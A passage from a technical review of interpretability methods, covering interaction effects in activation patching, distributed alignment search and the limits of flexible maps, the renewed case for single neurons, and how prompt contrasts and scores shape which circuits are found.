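Copying activations between runs raises a related problem. Corrupting a component in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted run give the same result only if the component does not interact with the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the relation as

loss from corrupting = gain from restoring + interaction.

For name mover 9.9, the gain from restoring was 2.575 and the loss from corrupting was only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. The head would rank first among heads if they were only restored, but twelfth if they were only corrupted.

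A toy network shows why the interaction depends on how far the patch moves the component. Let m be the component's output and b the information that bypasses it, both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The output score is

y = 3m + 2b − 2mb.

The clean score is 3. Changing m to 0 lowers it to 2, a loss of 1. Restoring m in the corrupted run raises the score from 0 to 3, a gain of 3, so the interaction is −2. If the patch moves m only half as far, between 1 and 0.5, the loss is 0.5 and the gain is 1.5, so the interaction also halves, to −1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the interaction grew roughly linearly with distance in six heads of GPT-2 Small.

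Results are therefore more reliable when the two prompts are similar, as the nearly identical rankings on the agreement task showed. On the indirect-object task, the rankings of GPT-2 Small's heads from corrupting and from restoring had a correlation of 0.919 when the contrasting prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation was only 0.15 when the contrasting prompt used unrelated names.

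Corrupting and restoring each push different heads down the ranking, so neither ranking is simply the correct one. Corrupting moved the four backup heads that behave like name movers from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128. Restoring pushed eight of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads out of the top 26. These heads signal that a name is repeated, which is of little use when the rest of the network is processing a prompt with no repeated name.

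Interactions also occur between groups of heads. Patching the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit with values from the unrelated-name prompts lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit contribute to the right answer when the circuit is intact, since patching them alone lowered the difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is patched, they shift the output towards the wrong name, so patching them as well raised the difference by 1.08.

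A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible interactions among two or more members, or about 67 million for 26 heads. Nobody can measure them all, so researchers have to choose which groups to test, as Lakretz and colleagues did with the short-range units. Gong and colleagues avoid listing the interactions by removing one known group and then testing each remaining head again. This works only if researchers already know which group to remove.

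### Coordinates, directions and learned subspaces

The LSTM ablations and most of the transformer studies tested components defined by the architecture, but a network need not store one property per neuron. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. It cited a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

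Suppose a network stores two properties, a and b, in two units as

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = a − b.

The base input has a = b = 1, so h = (2, 0). The source has a = b = −1, so h = (−2, 0). Copying h₁ from the source gives (−2, 0), which changes both properties. Patching along the direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, −2), which means a = −1 and b = 1, so only a changes, although no single unit holds either property.

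Giulianelli and colleagues took the direction for their LSTM edit from a probe. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns the direction, or a subspace of several directions, from the effects of interventions. In the form that Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out, it works as follows:

1. Write down an algorithm for the task and choose one of its intermediate variables.
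2. Take a base input and a source input, and calculate the algorithm's answer for the base when the variable has its value from the source.
3. Rotate the network's base and source states, swap a fixed number of the rotated coordinates, and rotate back.
4. Let the network finish its run, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent until it tends to give the algorithm's answer.
5. Repeat the swaps on new inputs and record how often the two answers agree.

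If W is the rotation and m a list of ones and zeros that marks the coordinates to swap, the edited state is

h′ = Wᵀ [(1 − m) · W h_base + m · W h_source].

In the original test task, the network received four short vectors and had to judge whether the first two matched, whether the last two matched, and whether those two judgements agreed. Suppose both pairs match in the base, so the answer is yes, but the first pair does not match in the source. Replacing the base's value for "first pair matches" with the source's value should change the answer to no. A good rotation produces this change and all the others that the algorithm predicts.

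### What too flexible a map can find

A rotation can reveal only properties that the network stores along straight directions, and some may not be stored that way. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map can replace the rotation, every algorithm that solves the task matches every network that solves it, under conditions that real networks roughly meet. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different internal states and that every output is reachable from some state in each layer.

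The first condition means that a state still identifies its input, so a map of unlimited flexibility can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input, compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, and after a swap return a state that leads to the required answer. The map itself then computes the algorithm, so the match is no longer evidence about the network.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the four-vector task, when the maps were rotations, the two algorithms that compare pairs matched the third layer much less closely than earlier layers. With a flexible map, they matched every layer almost perfectly, so the difference between layers had depended on the choice of map. Flexible maps also reached over 80% agreement in networks with random weights.

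They repeated the experiment with Pythia models on the indirect-object task. The algorithm's variable records which of the two names comes last before the answer. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models and could also match it to the 31- and 70-million-parameter versions, which cannot do the task even after training. In the 410-million-parameter version, rotations approached a perfect match only when training was complete.

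The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. Even the flexible maps stayed near 50% on the four-vector task for a third algorithm, which starts by copying the first vector. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the result to an older philosophical argument that almost anything can count as carrying out any computation if there are no limits on translation.

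Researchers should limit the map in advance and run the same search on an untrained network. If a rotation gives good agreement on the trained network and the untrained network does badly, the result is informative. It is still not proof, because Liu and Chen showed that ordinary DAS can succeed through pathways that the network never uses on natural inputs.

### The renewed case for neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Cammarata thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars is responding to pointed, V-shaped outlines, which both images contain. A neuron in a language model may likewise start with "iy", then extend to "diy" and "do it yourself",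 so its inputs look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know how each led to the next.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023 but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a sample of 500. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly, since they come from different models.

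Anthropic's researchers also returned to studying neurons, and found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is less convinced by Cammarata's essay. He objects that it defines a single meaning too loosely and doubts that such descriptions can guarantee a complete account.

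For interventions, a neuron must also have a substantial effect on the output. A neuron can have one clear meaning and still be among hundreds that carry the same property. Results on narrow tasks are encouraging. In each of the four models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the true-or-false verdict. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b needed only ten neurons at the subject, but its attention head passed on the grammatical number through a single direction in its output. The best unit to test may therefore differ from one point to another on the same route through the network.

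Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces, such as whole residual stream vectors, and moving to smaller ones and then to paths. Starting with single neurons makes it easier to miss a property that a network spreads over many of them.

### What the sentences and the score select

Templates can reveal a component whose effect is hard to see in ordinary text, as they did with LSTM unit 988. Rushing and Nanda found that an attention head has a sizeable direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so they examined each head on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. Averaging over ordinary text can make such a head look useless, while a template shows only one of its functions.

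The choice of contrasting sentence further limits which components the search finds. On the indirect-object task, when the contrasting prompt used three unrelated names, induction head 5.5 ranked second by the loss from corrupting it. When the prompt swapped the two names instead, 5.5 and the three other induction heads all fell outside the top 26. A swap still leaves one name repeated, so heads that detect repetition produce much the same output in both runs. A researcher who used only swapped names could therefore have published a circuit without induction heads, even though the model and task were the same in both experiments.

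The contrast even determines how strong an ablation is. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, replacing a neuron's activation with the value v gives

λ = 2(M − v)/Δ,

where M is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two statements and Δ is the second value minus the first. If the values are 3 and 7, setting the neuron to zero in the first statement gives λ = 10/4 = 2.5. This is further from the opposite value than the ordinary run is, so the edit strengthens the original signal. If the values are 4.5 and 5.5, zero gives λ = 10. An average over both pairs would combine two edits of very different strength under the name "zero ablation".

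Asiaee therefore proposes that researchers state which inputs and interventions a score covers. A test that swaps each internal variable with probability 0.1 supports a different claim from one that uses 0.5, even if both test the same proposed explanation. Researchers also need to specify what they mean by "natural". Liu and Chen estimated the natural ranges of neurons from the same templated prompts they intervened on, and they acknowledge that separate natural text would give a stricter standard.

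Two-answer scores miss damage that affects both answers equally. Gong and colleagues use a score that covers the whole vocabulary,

E = Σ p(w) (v(w) − v̄)²,

where p(w) is the original probability of word w, v(w) is the change in its logit and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Suppose "greet" and "greets" have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, and an edit lowers both logits by 5 without changing any others. The logit difference stays the same, but E is 0.04 × 0.96 × 25 = 0.96.

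A score based on the change in each head's direct effect on the two names identified the backup heads with an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.941 for the whole-vocabulary score. Measuring only two answers can be enough when the researcher already knows which behaviour to look for, but a whole-vocabulary score is more useful for checking whether an edit had other effects.

Circuits found on one set of sentences partly carry over to others. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b worked on Wikipedia sentences but failed when an adverb was added, and most of the important indirect-object heads in GPT-2 Medium were also used in the colour task. Descriptions of what the components do have generalised less well. For example, the simple account of induction heads did not explain most of their effect on web text. An experiment on templates is therefore better evidence that a component matters for a behaviour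 than that it has no other role.

### The main experiments compared

In the last column of the table, "tested" means that the researchers ran an experiment that could have counted against the assumption.

| Study | Replacement value | Part edited | Score | Assumptions kept or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giulianelli and colleagues | small step along a probe's gradient | hidden and cell states of an LSTM | accuracy on two verb forms | Used directions instead of units; kept the two-answer score but also checked perplexity |
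| Lakretz and colleagues | zero | single LSTM units, then groups | accuracy on two verb forms | Tested separate effects with groups, and templates with Wikipedia sentences; kept units |
| Vig and colleagues | value from a contrasting prompt | neurons and attention weights | probability ratio | Tested separate effects against joint ones; kept neurons, heads and templates |
| Geiger and colleagues | value from another example | one vector in BERT | match with an algorithm's answer | Tested every pair of examples in the dataset; kept whole vectors |
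| Finlayson and colleagues | value from the sentence with the other number | single neurons and heads | probability ratio | Tested six sentence structures; kept separate effects and neurons |
| Meng and colleagues | clean value restored after noise | residual stream vectors and windows of layers | probability of the right answer | Tested windows of layers together; kept restoration as the measure of importance |
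| Wang and colleagues | value from a prompt with unrelated names, or an average | heads and the paths between them | logit difference | Tested separate effects by removing groups; kept heads and one type of sentence |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | value from another input | sets of paths | change in loss on each token | Tested an account of induction heads on ordinary text; kept heads and paths |
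| McGrath and colleagues | value from other prompts | whole layers | logit of the top word | Tested whether separate effects match direct effects; kept factual prompts |
| Yao and colleagues | average, or value from the other subject | 18 neurons and one head | logit difference | Tested the components together and on natural sentences; kept the two-answer score |
| Sutter and colleagues | swapped coordinates after a learned map | subspaces, straight or curved | match with an algorithm's answer | Tested the choice of unit with maps of different flexibility and untrained networks |
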